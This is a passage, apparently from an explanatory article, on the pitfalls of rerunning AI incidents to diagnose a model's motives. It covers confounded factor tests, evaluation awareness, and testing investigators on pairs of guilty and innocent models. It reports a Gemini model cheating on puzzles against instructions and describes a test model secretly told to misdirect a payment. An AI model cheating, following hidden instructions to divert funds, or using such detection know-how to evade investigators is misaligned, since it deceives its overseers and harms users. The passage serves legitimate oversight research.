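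Investigators also have to assume that the change affects only the factor they mean to test and leaves the motive itself alone. The warning-shot post warns that an edit may have side effects or may not fully remove the factor. And when either of two factors is enough to produce the action, removing just one may make no difference. In Singh and Kroiz's experiment, changing the surveillance client's country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it lowered the disclosure rate once the researchers had removed several stronger reasons for concern. An investigator who tests factors one at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

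The model must also interpret the changed situation as the investigator intends, and the rerun must resemble the original incident. Recreating the incident requires a saved transcript and a copy of the files, and even these may not be enough if the model used outside services that have since changed. A poor recreation can also introduce evaluation awareness that was absent from the original incident.

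Finally, an experiment can identify the true explanation only if the investigator has considered it. The results can strongly suggest that a system was avoiding effort rather than misunderstanding the task, when it actually had a third motive that would produce the same behaviour. Testing the system in more varied situations reduces this risk and shows how far a motive extends. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated on puzzles despite instructions not to, but mostly stopped when it was playing against a human. That difference would not be expected if the model were broadly indifferent to rules.

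The post suggests testing the whole method on pairs of models that take the same action for different reasons, and it describes a rough trial with a payment task. One model had secret instructions to send money to an address one letter different from a friend's. The other paid the friend normally, but the researchers then changed the address throughout the record so that the model appeared to have innocently paid the wrong one. The investigator has to incriminate the first model and clear the second. With enough such pairs, researchers could measure how often the method blames an innocent model or clears a guilty one.
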